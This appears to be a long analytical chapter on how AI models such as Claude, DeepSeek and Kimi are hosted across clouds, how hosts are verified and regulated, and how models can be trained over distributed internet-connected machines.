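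Google Cloud tells customers that they must allow it to share Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic, but Anthropic tells them that the data stays in Google's cloud. One of these accounts is probably out of date, since Amazon's terms changed in the same direction, though a hospital would want its contract to settle the question. Either way, Google can read requests that its automated checks flag, and can suspend the customer.

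Anthropic also plans to keep large customers' monitoring data in cloud storage that they control, as *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes. Anthropic worked on the system with more than 100 customers and all three clouds. Each customer would then hold the evidence about its own use, which is easier to accept from an established hospital than from an unknown start-up.

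Finding the cause of a bad summary can also require more than one company. Every answer from Claude Platform on AWS comes with two reference numbers, one for AWS's records and one for Anthropic's support staff. AWS records individual model requests there only if the customer turns on logging and pays for it. If a summary on Bedrock omits an allergy, the hospital has to ask AWS, which runs the machines but did not train the model. Anthropic's engineers, who understand the model, cannot look at the machines.

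### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's postmortem shows how hard this can be even for the company that built the model. In early August 2025 some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three separate faults in the software around the model, whose weights had not changed.

The earliest fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Engineers had set up those servers for a coming feature that let the model take in up to a million tokens at once, and they gave worse answers to ordinary short requests. At first this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service. On 29 August a routine change to how work was spread among servers misdirected many more short requests, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. A user whose first message went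 to a wrong server was likely to stay there for the rest of the conversation.

Anthropic introduced the other two faults in late August, and both involved Google's TPUs. A mistake in the settings of the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious error.

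The remaining fault sometimes had nearly the opposite effect and removed the most likely token from consideration. A model writes one token at a time by calculating a probability for each possible next token, keeping the likely ones and picking among them at random. On TPUs, many chips share this work. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so different parts of the program could get different results for which token was most likely, and that token might be dropped. In a hospital summary, the missing token could be the start of the word "penicillin".

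Anthropic had met a version of this problem in December 2024 and written a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a different bug. To save time, the program used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and the method returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. Switching on debugging tools could even change whether it failed. Anthropic replaced it with a slightly slower exact method.

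| Fault | Chips | Anthropic's own API | Amazon Bedrock | Google's Vertex AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | None in particular | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests | Under 0.0004% of requests |
| Nonsensical tokens | Google TPUs | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4; share not published | None | None |
| Most likely token missing | Google TPUs | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; share not published | None | None |

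The two faults that arose on Google's chips did not affect customers who bought Claude from Google, evidently because the faulty changes had reached only the servers that Anthropic ran for its own API. The routing fault also affected the other hosts, but its peak on Bedrock was about one-ninetieth of its peak on Anthropic's own service.

A fault that affects a small share of messages can still affect many people. If each message had an independent 0.8 percent chance of going wrong, someone who sent 50 messages would have a 33 percent chance of at least one bad answer. The real messages were not independent, because of the sticky routing. But Anthropic reported that about 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, its programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

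Anthropic took 30 days to deploy a fix for the routing fault, and nearly two weeks more to finish rolling it out to the other hosts. Its standard tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could open, so they struggled to find examples of the failures. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not seem to have a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the routing. Anthropic was still adding an affected model to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September.

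Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by giving them a worse model at busy times. Anthropic denied this, saying it never lowers quality because of demand. The detail in its report makes the denial credible, but outsiders had no records to check it against. A customer who sends the same test questions to Claude through two hosts can at least notice when one starts to do worse, and the September figures suggest this comparison would have worked.

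### What a second host is worth

A second host also helps when a service stops altogether. If a service works 99.5 percent of the time, it is down for about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year. A hospital that can switch instantly between two such services loses its summaries only when both are down. If their failures are independent, the chance of that at any moment is 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.000025, which is about 13 minutes a year.

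If one cause of failure, such as a faulty update to the model, stopped both services at once for 0.1 percent of the year, it would add nearly 9 hours of downtime. A third independent host would remove almost all of the remaining 13 minutes but none of those 9 hours. A customer with two hosts therefore gains much more from reducing what they share than from adding a third.

The six ways of buying Claude overlap in who runs them and where they run. Anthropic notes that Claude Platform on AWS has its own pool of computing capacity, separate from Bedrock's, so customers can move work between them if one fails. But both depend on Amazon's data centres and sign-in system. Claude Platform on AWS and Foundry use different clouds for some models, but Anthropic operates both, so one bad change could affect them both. Bedrock and the Google-managed version share neither an operator nor a data centre,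 so they are the best pair for this kind of backup.

Switching isn't instant either. Amazon and Google differ in their sign-in methods, some model names and some features, so the hospital would have to build and test both connections in advance. If it had 20 short outages a year and took 10 minutes to switch each time, it would lose more than 3 hours. If it relied on HIPAA cover, it also could not send patient records to Claude Platform on AWS in an emergency, because that service isn't covered.

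In October 2025, a fault in the system that directs traffic to one of Amazon's databases disrupted many AWS services in northern Virginia for nearly 15 hours. Google's cloud kept running, and a second host is most useful in this kind of failure.

A government order, not a technical failure, caused the largest recent interruption to Claude. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a way of getting around Fable's safeguards, and said that the flaws found with this technique were minor and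 that other public models could find them too.

Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access on Bedrock as well, InfoQ reported. Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access worldwide. The interruption had lasted about 18 days, or some 430 hours, ten times the yearly downtime in the example. Accounts with three clouds would not have helped, because the order applied to the models themselves. Anthropic's older models remained available, so a hospital that had also tested its summaries on Claude Opus 4.8 could have carried on. Protection against an order aimed at a whole developer would require a second developer's model.

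### More copies to guard

A customer loses service only if every host fails, so each independent host reduces the risk of an outage. It also increases the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. If each of three hosts had a 1 percent chance a year of having the weights stolen, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 3 percent a year.

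A new host brings its own buildings and administrators, engineers who maintain the chips and their software, suppliers who service the equipment, and a route by which new versions of the weights arrive. Anthropic lists 27 AWS regions, each a group of data centres, from which customers can use Claude on Bedrock. Many of these regions may pass requests on to others, so they don't all need a copy of the weights. But seven, including Tokyo, Stockholm and Ohio, can handle a request without sending it elsewhere, so each must hold the weights of at least one Claude model.

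The best-known scale for this kind of protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND. Each of the scale's five levels is defined by the attackers that a developer could probably stop: amateurs, opportunistic professional hackers, criminal groups and insiders, routine operations by the most capable states, and operations that those states treat as a top priority. Nevo and colleagues described 38 ways of stealing weights. They advised developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access, which is hard to do when a model runs on three clouds.

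Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The new standard was meant to stop capable attackers other than governments, and one of its measures limits how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. Answers are tiny compared with a file of weights, so the limit can slow a thief without much effect on customers. At one megabyte a second, copying a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Every host needs a limit like this, since a thief would choose the host without one. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to show how models in a partner's environment would meet the same standard. But Anthropic did not claim that the standard would stop sophisticated insiders, and a cloud engineer with lasting access to the machines that run Claude could be one.

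In spring 2026, a small group of outsiders in a private online forum reportedly started using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited test release, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2026). The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. It then guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's earlier practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training work, as Fortune (2026) reported. The group had reportedly been using the model regularly, though not for hacking.

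Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and said it had no sign that its own systems were affected. Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone took the weights. The group could send requests to the model, which Anthropic could stop by cancelling the credentials. Stolen weights could not be revoked this way. None of the large clouds was reported to be at fault, but the case is relevant to them because the weak point was one person at a partner company, and every additional host has many people in similar positions.

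However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have defended large data centres against criminals and foreign governments for much longer than Anthropic has existed, and they can spread the cost of guards, specialist staff and secure hardware over millions of customers. Anthropic itself directs organisations that need certain demanding American government security approvals, including two used for military data, to Amazon's Bedrock service rather than to the version of Claude that Anthropic runs on Amazon's machines. Those approvals mainly concern customers' data, but a company that can keep foreign intelligence services away from military data may well be better at protecting weights than a young developer.

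The argument is stronger for moving the weights to a cloud than for adding clouds. Suppose a developer's own systems have a 3 percent chance a year of losing the weights and a large cloud's have a 0.5 percent chance. If the developer keeps its own copy and gives copies to two clouds, the total risk rises from 3 percent to about 4 percent. If it instead moves everything to one cloud, the risk falls to 0.5 percent, but the developer depends on a single supplier, much as OpenAI depended on Azure.

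## DeepSeek and Kimi: published models run by many hosts

Anthropic chooses which clouds may run Claude and binds them by contract. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese companies that make the DeepSeek and Kimi models, instead publish their weights, so any company with enough chips can host the models without asking permission, and many do. AI Ping is a Chinese service that passes each request to one of many hosts. In the last quarter of 2025 it had 29 hosts, and 24 of them offered at least one DeepSeek model, according to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026).

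The hospital could therefore send its records to any of two dozen companies, including DeepSeek, or run the model itself. A single large host would need fewer chips for the same work. Competition among many hosts holds prices down but also gives each one a reason to save money in ways customers can't see.

### Why a busy host is a cheap host

To produce a token, a chip must first read the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic that follows. One reading can serve many requests, so hosts process requests in batches. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (Mazurek and Schreiber, 2025) describes the reading time as a fixed amount that users share. If a hundred users share a reading, each accounts for about a hundredth of that time.

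DeepSeek's models make this harder because they are mixtures of experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Most of the weights belong to "experts". Each of 58 layers has 256 experts, and the model uses eight of them for each token. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but two tokens in the same batch usually need different experts, so they share little of the reading.

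A simple calculation shows how many users it takes to overcome this. If the model assigned each token 8 of a layer's 256 experts at random, the chance that a given token didn't use a particular expert would be 248/256. A batch of B tokens would then need, on average, 256 × (1 − (248/256)^B) different experts in each layer.

| Tokens processed together | Different experts needed per layer | Experts read per token |
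| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 70 | 7 |
| 100 | 245 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 256 | 0.26 |

Increasing the batch from one token to ten would cut an ordinary model's memory reads per token by 90 percent. Here they fall by only about an eighth, and the large reductions come with batches of hundreds of tokens. Real models use some experts more than others, so the true figures differ somewhat.

Batches this large need more memory than one server has. According to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an English version of a post by DeepSeek, DeepSeek spreads the experts over 144 chips when the model is writing answers, so each chip holds only a few experts and stays busy. Another 32 chips process the incoming text. At $2 an hour per chip, the rental price DeepSeek assumes, these 176 chips cost $8,448 a day. A hospital that rented them all for itself to write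 2,000 summaries a day would pay more than $4 per summary. It could run the model on fewer chips, but its batches would be smaller and each token would cost more.

A host can also save work by caching the results of processing text it expects to see again. The hospital's software might send the same 3,000-token instruction with every 2,000-token record. At DeepSeek's early-2025 prices for its R1 model, $0.55 per million new input tokens and $0.14 per million cached ones, reusing the instruction would cut the input bill by about 45 percent. The saving depends on the request reaching a host that has already cached the instruction.

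### One day of DeepSeek's accounts

DeepSeek published figures for its whole service, including its website, app and API, for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025. It used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost was 226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072. DeepSeek's theoretical revenue figure assumes that it sold every token at the full price of R1.

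| Type of token | Tokens in the day | R1 price per million | Revenue at that price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input from the cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| New input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total was $562,027, and the small difference comes from rounding in the token counts. Subtracting the $87,072 cost leaves a profit of $474,955, or 545 percent of the cost. Most companies state profit as a share of revenue, which here would be about 85 percent.

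DeepSeek did not earn this much. *China's DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day*, a Reuters report by Baptista, gives the company's explanation that its V3 model was cheaper than R1, that the website and app were free, and that developers paid less at quiet times. DeepSeek didn't publish its actual revenue. About 15 percent of the theoretical revenue would have covered the cost of the chips, and a quarter of it would have left a profit of 61 percent of cost. That cost includes only chip rental, not training, research or staff, so the figures show that running the models was cheap, but not that the company was profitable.

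DeepSeek also lowered its costs by training models as well as running them. It used 278 servers for inference at peak, and when demand fell at night it moved some of them to research and training. Keeping all 278 on inference all day would have cost $106,752, or 23 percent more than DeepSeek's actual cost. A host that does no research has to find another use for its idle chips, such as selling overnight work at a discount.

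Others could copy DeepSeek's engineering, partly because the company published much of it. The SGLang Team, which makes a free program for running models, describes a copy of the system on 96 Nvidia H100 chips in *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). In separate tests of reading input and writing output, the copy came within about 6 percent of DeepSeek's published speeds, though one test assumed perfectly balanced work and the other simulated one of DeepSeek's techniques. The copy wrote output up to five times as fast as a simpler arrangement of the same chips.

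The team put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of DeepSeek's price for its chat model. That is what a server generating 22,300 tokens a second would cost at $2 per chip-hour, so the figure seems to leave out idle time and the servers that process the input. Even so, a host with 96 chips and free software could compete with the developer on cost.

### What pooling saves

Demand changes from minute to minute, so every host needs some spare capacity. If customers send requests independently, the typical size of these swings grows with the square root of the load. A host with an average load of R therefore needs about R + 2√R units of capacity to meet demand about 98 percent of the time.

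With an average load of 100, a host needs 100 + 2 × 10 = 120 units, so ten such hosts need 1,200. A single host with a load of 1,000 needs about 1,063, because busy moments for some customers coincide with quiet moments for others. Pooling saves 137 units, or 11 percent. Merging ten hosts that each have a load of 1,000 would save about 4 percent, so pooling is a much stronger reason for having one host when the hosts are small.

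Pooling doesn't reduce peaks that all customers share. Li and colleagues found that requests on AI Ping were lowest between 6 and 8 in the morning and highest between 3 and 4 in the afternoon, and that 89 percent came from within China. DeepSeek's peak number of servers is 23 percent above its average. If every load rose by that much in the afternoon, ten hosts would need about 1,452 units in total and one host 1,300. Pooling would still save about 150 units, but both arrangements would need another 230 for the afternoon rise, and a merger couldn't remove those unless it brought in customers from other time zones.

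Independent hosts can also get part of the gain without merging, if a service like AI Ping sends each request to a host with room for it. Li and colleagues calculated that choosing hosts this way would have cut the cost of about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B by 38 percent, from 7,355 yuan at Alibaba's official price to 4,577. With DeepSeek-V3.2, answers arrived about 90 percent faster on average than when using DeepSeek directly. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, and they didn't measure whether the cheaper or faster answers were as good.

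### Competition, and what customers can see

Li and colleagues found that most of the host prices they compared for popular Chinese models were within 5 percent of the developer's official price. Speed and the amount of text a host accepted varied far more.

Prices vary more for gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI published. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that offered it in a snapshot published in May 2026. Prices ranged from $0.20 to $0.65 per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for each output token, and speeds ranged from 248 to 2,988 tokens a second. One likely reason for the wider price range is that the comparison included no service run by OpenAI, so hosts had no official price to follow.

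These differences matter little to the hospital. A summary with 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost between $0.0008 and $0.0026. For 100,000 summaries a year, the cheapest service would cost $80 and the most expensive $260. The $180 saving would barely cover a morning of an expert's time to compare the hosts, which is an example of what Coase described as the cost of using a market.

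Accuracy is harder to see. Six of the 19 services ran versions with lower numerical precision or names such as "Turbo", and on average they scored 5.5 points lower on one set of mathematics problems and 9 points lower on a harder one. The paper gives the widest gap on the harder set as 9.5 points in its detailed results but 12.5 in its summary, so its figures need some caution. Some hosts used the product's name to disclose the change. A customer who compares only prices and speeds has no reason to pay for precision, and a host that keeps it has higher costs than rivals that reduce it.

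### How to test a host from outside

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a cheap way to check whether a host is running the model it advertises. The test collects about ten answers to each prompt from the host and from a trusted copy of the model, then compares how alike the two sets are. It needs many answers because models choose their words partly at random, and two single answers will usually differ even if the host is running the right model.

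Their main measure of likeness counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. The tester averages this count over pairs of answers from the trusted copy, over pairs from the host, and over mixed pairs with one answer from each. The score is the sum of the first two averages minus twice the mixed one. If the host runs the same model, the three averages are about equal and the score is near zero. If pairs from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, pairs from the host at 18 and mixed pairs at 11, the score is 12 + 18 − 22 = 8.

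To find out whether a score of 8 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two new groups and recalculate the score, thousands of times. If the model is the same, the original score should be typical of the shuffled ones. If only a few shuffles in a thousand reach 8, the models probably differ.

That summer the researchers tested 31 services from nine hosts of Llama, Meta's open-weight models. They counted a service as faithful if it matched either the full-precision model or the common 16-bit version, and 11 matched neither. All of Perplexity's services failed every test, while all those of Deepinfra, Together AI and Microsoft's Azure passed. The tests had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, so chance would explain less than one of the 11 failures. Each test cost at most a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and that no host saw the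 results before publication.

One of the services that failed the test differed from Meta's weights about as much as Llama differs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a difference does not always mean lower quality. Larger differences correlated only moderately with larger gaps in coding accuracy, and the test cannot identify what a host changed. All these hosts have had two years to change their services, so the results are not a guide to which host to choose now.

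### What goes wrong

The best-known cause is quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer digits. A 4-bit weight takes a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one, so a host can fit a larger model or more users on each chip. The effect of lower precision depends on how the developer trained the model. DeepSeek runs its own service largely on 8-bit numbers, but it also trained the model that way.

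Another cause is the template, the standard text that a host's software wraps around each request to mark whose turn it is and which tools the model may use. A model given an unfamiliar template may ignore a tool or call it in the wrong format. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and according to *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on its blog, Kimi K2 used tools best with vLLM after corrections to the templates that came with the model, so some of the trouble began in the developer's own files.

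Hosts also differ in how much text they accept at once. Li and colleagues point out that a shorter limit matters only when a document exceeds it, but the service is then unusable for that task. In Gao, Wang and Yu's comparison, the longest input that gpt-oss-120B could handle accurately was 90,000 tokens on one service and 130,000 on another. The second service might process a patient record of 110,000 tokens accurately, while the first might miss an allergy in it. Li and colleagues also saw services return empty responses marked as successful, which the hospital's software could mistake for a patient with no history.

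Many differences between hosts arise without any intent to deceive. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that one small DeepSeek model's score on school mathematics varied by up to 16.6 percentage points depending on the program used to run it. Speed can depend on the software too. After DeepSeek released its V4 model, the chip maker AMD made it run more than 100 times faster on AMD chips within 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*. A hospital that tested an AMD-based host in the first week would have learned little about its speed a month later.

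*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only the software for the part of the model that relates words to each other. This changed the wording of the answers on between 39 and 55 percent of prompts, depending on the model, while repeated runs with the same software differed on fewer than 1 percent. In the cleanest comparison, accuracy was 90.2 percent with one piece of software and 92.6 percent with the other. A tester who treated every change in wording as cheating would therefore accuse many honest hosts.

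### Moonshot checks its own hosts

After Moonshot released its Kimi model K2 Thinking, many users reported worse results than expected. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of these cases to wrong settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Moonshot's own API now enforces the right settings. But Moonshot also found widespread differences between its service and outside hosts, and concluded that quality becomes harder to control as more companies run a model.

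Moonshot's first test of hosts focused on tool use, because an agent that fails to look something up, or sends a badly formed request, can spoil all its later steps. According to *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, EvalScope's guide to one version of the test, it sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's API. One score measures how closely the host's model matches Moonshot's in choosing when to use a tool. If Moonshot's model uses a tool on 50 prompts, the host's on 45, and 40 of those prompts are the same, the score is 2 × 40 / (50 + 45), or 84 percent. The test also checks whether each request to a tool follows the required format.

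Moonshot published results for K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025 in *K2 Vendor Verifier*. The model made 1,958 tool requests on Moonshot's own service and 1,703 on Fireworks, an American host. Every request had the right format, so a test of format alone would have missed that the model made 13 percent fewer requests on Fireworks. The results give a similarity of "at least 73 percent" for Moonshot's own faster service, so the company apparently doesn't expect complete agreement even from its own services.

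The newer version of the tool, which Moonshot released with Kimi K2.6, adds tests of settings, images, long mathematical answers and programming. The long answers can expose faults in precision and memory that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, or 240 chip-hours. That would cost $480 at DeepSeek's price of $2 per chip-hour, so a hospital would probably rely on Moonshot's published scores. But Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the hosts it grades. It has published most of the test code, which helps because a host that disputes its score can repeat those tests.

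Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models and works with the makers of vLLM and SGLang to fix faults at the source. It has to persuade others to make these fixes, while a developer that ran every copy would have the authority to make them.

### A host that cheats only sometimes

A dishonest host could send most requests to the proper model and a few to a cheaper one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of test requests needed to detect this. If the host uses the cheaper model for a share ε of requests, and each substituted answer has a chance q of revealing the substitution, a tester needs about ln(1/δ)/(εq) requests to keep the risk of missing it below δ.

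If the host substitutes 10 percent of requests, a fifth of the substituted answers are recognisable, and the tester accepts a 5 percent risk of missing the substitution, the tester needs 3/(0.1 × 0.2), or about 150, requests. If the host substitutes 1 percent, the tester needs about 1,500. In practice the tester needs more, because genuine answers can also look suspicious. In that study, about 5 percent of genuine answers raised a false alarm, and the chance of recognising a 4-bit model depended on the model and the questions.

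Other methods require more work from the host or the tester. *DiFR* (2025) compares a host's tokens with what a tester's own copy of the model would produce. This reliably detected 4-bit weights even when the honest copies ran on different chips and software, but sometimes missed a temperature that was wrong by only 0.1. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) requires the host to prove mathematically that it ran a small random sample of requests correctly, and reports that this slowed the service by less than 1 percent. A few years ago such proofs were too slow to be practical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin mention one that took 41 minutes for a single prediction by a tiny model.

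Proofs need the host's cooperation, so a customer would have to require them in the contract. They could let a court enforce part of a quality that is otherwise non-contractible. A proof can show that the right model wrote a summary, but not that the summary is good. Outside tests show even less, because a service that passes has only matched the reference on the sampled questions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) gives this warning about its own tests of companies that resell closed models.

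### Who answers for a published model

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of work and be built into other companies' products. The developer that puts such a model on the European market is its provider and must, among other things, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers that publish models under a free and open licence are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations.

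These duties stay with the developer when other companies use the model. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, if a software company builds Kimi into the hospital's records system and sells it in Europe, Moonshot keeps the duties for the model and the software company has those for the system. This division of duties changes if Moonshot has clearly excluded the European market.

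A company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this means using more than one-third of the computing power that the original training took. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects most modifications to fall below this threshold. If a model took 3 × 10^24 calculations to train, a company would need more than 10^24 to exceed the threshold, and adapting the model to a hospital's records might take a thousandth of that. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains that when a company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

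| What a company does with a published model | Who has the EU's duties for the model |
| --- | --- |
| Hosts it unchanged | The developer |
| Modifies it with little computing power | The developer |
| Modifies it with more than a third of the original computing power | The developer for the original, the modifier for its changes |
| Does the same to a model with systemic risk | The developer for the original, and the modifier for all the systemic-risk duties |

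The last row comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The one-third test does not apply to developers who modify their own models. If DeepSeek trains its own model further, the result legally remains the same model, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to harm. A company could train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with far less than a third of the original computing power. Quantisation uses almost none, so a host that reduces precision stays below the threshold no matter how many allergies the model then misses. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the threshold as indicative, which leaves the Commission some room to treat a modification differently if it uses little computing power but changes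 the model drastically. The Commission has not made the host a separate party with its own duties for the model.

If the summary omits an allergy, the hospital's claim against the host therefore depends mainly on their contract and general liability law. To win, the hospital may have to prove that the host changed the model, which is hard months later if nobody kept the prompt, the settings and the output. The hospital could avoid that problem by hosting the model itself, but it would then have no outside host to hold liable.

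### What a developer can no longer do

When Anthropic found faults in its service in August 2025, it fixed its own servers and rolled the fixes out to the other hosts. Moonshot can publish a corrected template, but every host has to notice it and install it. Many users also stay with old versions by choice. Li and colleagues found that customers kept using DeepSeek's V3 and R1 after V3.1 and V3.2 came out, probably in part because they had already tested their products with the older models. The hospital might do the same. Keeping its own copy protects it from hold-up, but a dangerous flaw can then survive for as long as anyone runs the old version.

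A developer also cannot withdraw a published model. If a government gave DeepSeek an order like the one that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company could close its own API and ask websites to remove the files, but hosts abroad and anyone with a private copy could keep running the model. For the same reason, no single order or bankruptcy can cut off the hospital's service.

Publishing a model weakens monitoring more than anything else. DeepSeek can keep its own customers' requests and search them for attacks, as Anthropic and its hosts do for Fable, but an attacker can use another host. An attacker can also run the model on rented chips and remove any safeguards around it, and then no host has a record of the requests. For a hospital, running the model itself is the most private option, because patient records never have to leave its own computers.

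## INTELLECT and its successors: training spread across many owners

DeepSeek and Moonshot let others host their models, but they train those models themselves. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect asked companies and individuals around the world to lend it computers to train a model called INTELLECT-1. Several other groups have since tried this with larger models or more contributors. The main technical obstacle is that the machines have to exchange information over ordinary internet connections.

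### Why training normally happens in one place

During training, a model predicts the next token in a piece of text, and the software calculates how to change each weight to make that prediction slightly better. Engineers call these proposed changes gradients. In the simplest arrangement, each machine has its own copy of the weights and works on different text. At the end of every step, the machines share their gradients, average them and all apply the same change, so the copies stay identical. No machine can start the next step until it has the average.

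Data centres can share results after every training step because special links carry tens of gigabytes a second between their servers. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, less than a thousandth of that. At that speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with step-by-step sharing would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

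Breakdowns are also a problem, because one failed machine can stop all the others. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A company that owns all its machines can swap in a spare and restart from a saved copy, but a volunteer may switch a machine off and never come back.

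INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion weights. If each gradient takes up four bytes, one machine has 40 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits, to share. Sending that over a connection of 1 gigabit a second takes 320 seconds. The training itself took INTELLECT-1's machines about 23 seconds a step, so they would have spent 93 percent of their time waiting if they had shared gradients this way after every step.

### DiLoCo, step by step

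Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way to wait much less often. In the method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe, each participant trains alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. A participant here can be one machine or a whole cluster. One round goes like this:

1. Every participant starts with the same weights.
2. Each trains its own copy on its own share of the text, without contacting the others.
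3. Each subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference sums up everything that changed during its solo training.
4. The participants share these differences and average them.
5. An "outer" update moves the old weights by the average difference, plus part of the movement from earlier rounds (known as momentum). Everyone copies the result and starts again.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and four participants finish the round with 0.90, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.96. The differences are 0.10, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.04, which average 0.07, so the simplest outer update sets the weight to 0.93. If earlier rounds had also lowered this weight, momentum would push it a little below 0.93.

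INTELLECT-1 ran 100 training steps per round and shared each number in one byte instead of four, which cut traffic by a factor of 100 × 4 = 400. Each participant shared 10 gigabytes per round, which takes about 80 seconds at 1 gigabit a second. With 38 minutes between exchanges, the machines in this example would be training 97 percent of the time.

The calculation assumes the simplest exchange, in which each participant sends its differences once and receives the average once, at the same time. INTELLECT-1's machines instead passed the data around a ring, which moves roughly twice as much over each connection, and the connections varied widely.

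The method lowers model quality because copies that train alone drift apart. In the original experiments by Douillard and colleagues, with eight participants and 500 steps a round, this loss hardly showed. DiLoCo reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error in which lower is better) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for machines that shared at every step and used the same amount of computing. But the largest model in those experiments had 400 million weights, a twenty-fifth of INTELLECT-1's. From later experiments, Epoch AI concludes that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing as a single site for the same result.

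### INTELLECT-1, late 2024

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on a trillion tokens between 10 October and 22 November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) lists 30 contributors, some companies and others individuals known only by their online names. The run began with four machines and grew to as many as 14, spread across North America, Europe and Asia. Each machine had eight Nvidia H100 chips.

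INTELLECT-1 used its machines efficiently. When they were all in the United States, an exchange usually took 103 seconds and the machines were training 96 percent of the time. When they were spread across three continents, an exchange took 469 seconds and they were training 83 percent of the time. INTELLECT-1 used 36 to 41 percent of its chips' theoretical speed for training. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) gives 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3, though Meta used about 140 times as many chips.

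The software dropped any machine that stopped responding for six seconds, and the others continued training. Adding a machine was slower, because the whole run paused for up to an hour while the new machine copied the weights. The run could not continue when four of twelve machines disappeared at once, so the team went back to a saved copy.

The quality was less impressive. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

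| Model | Weights | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
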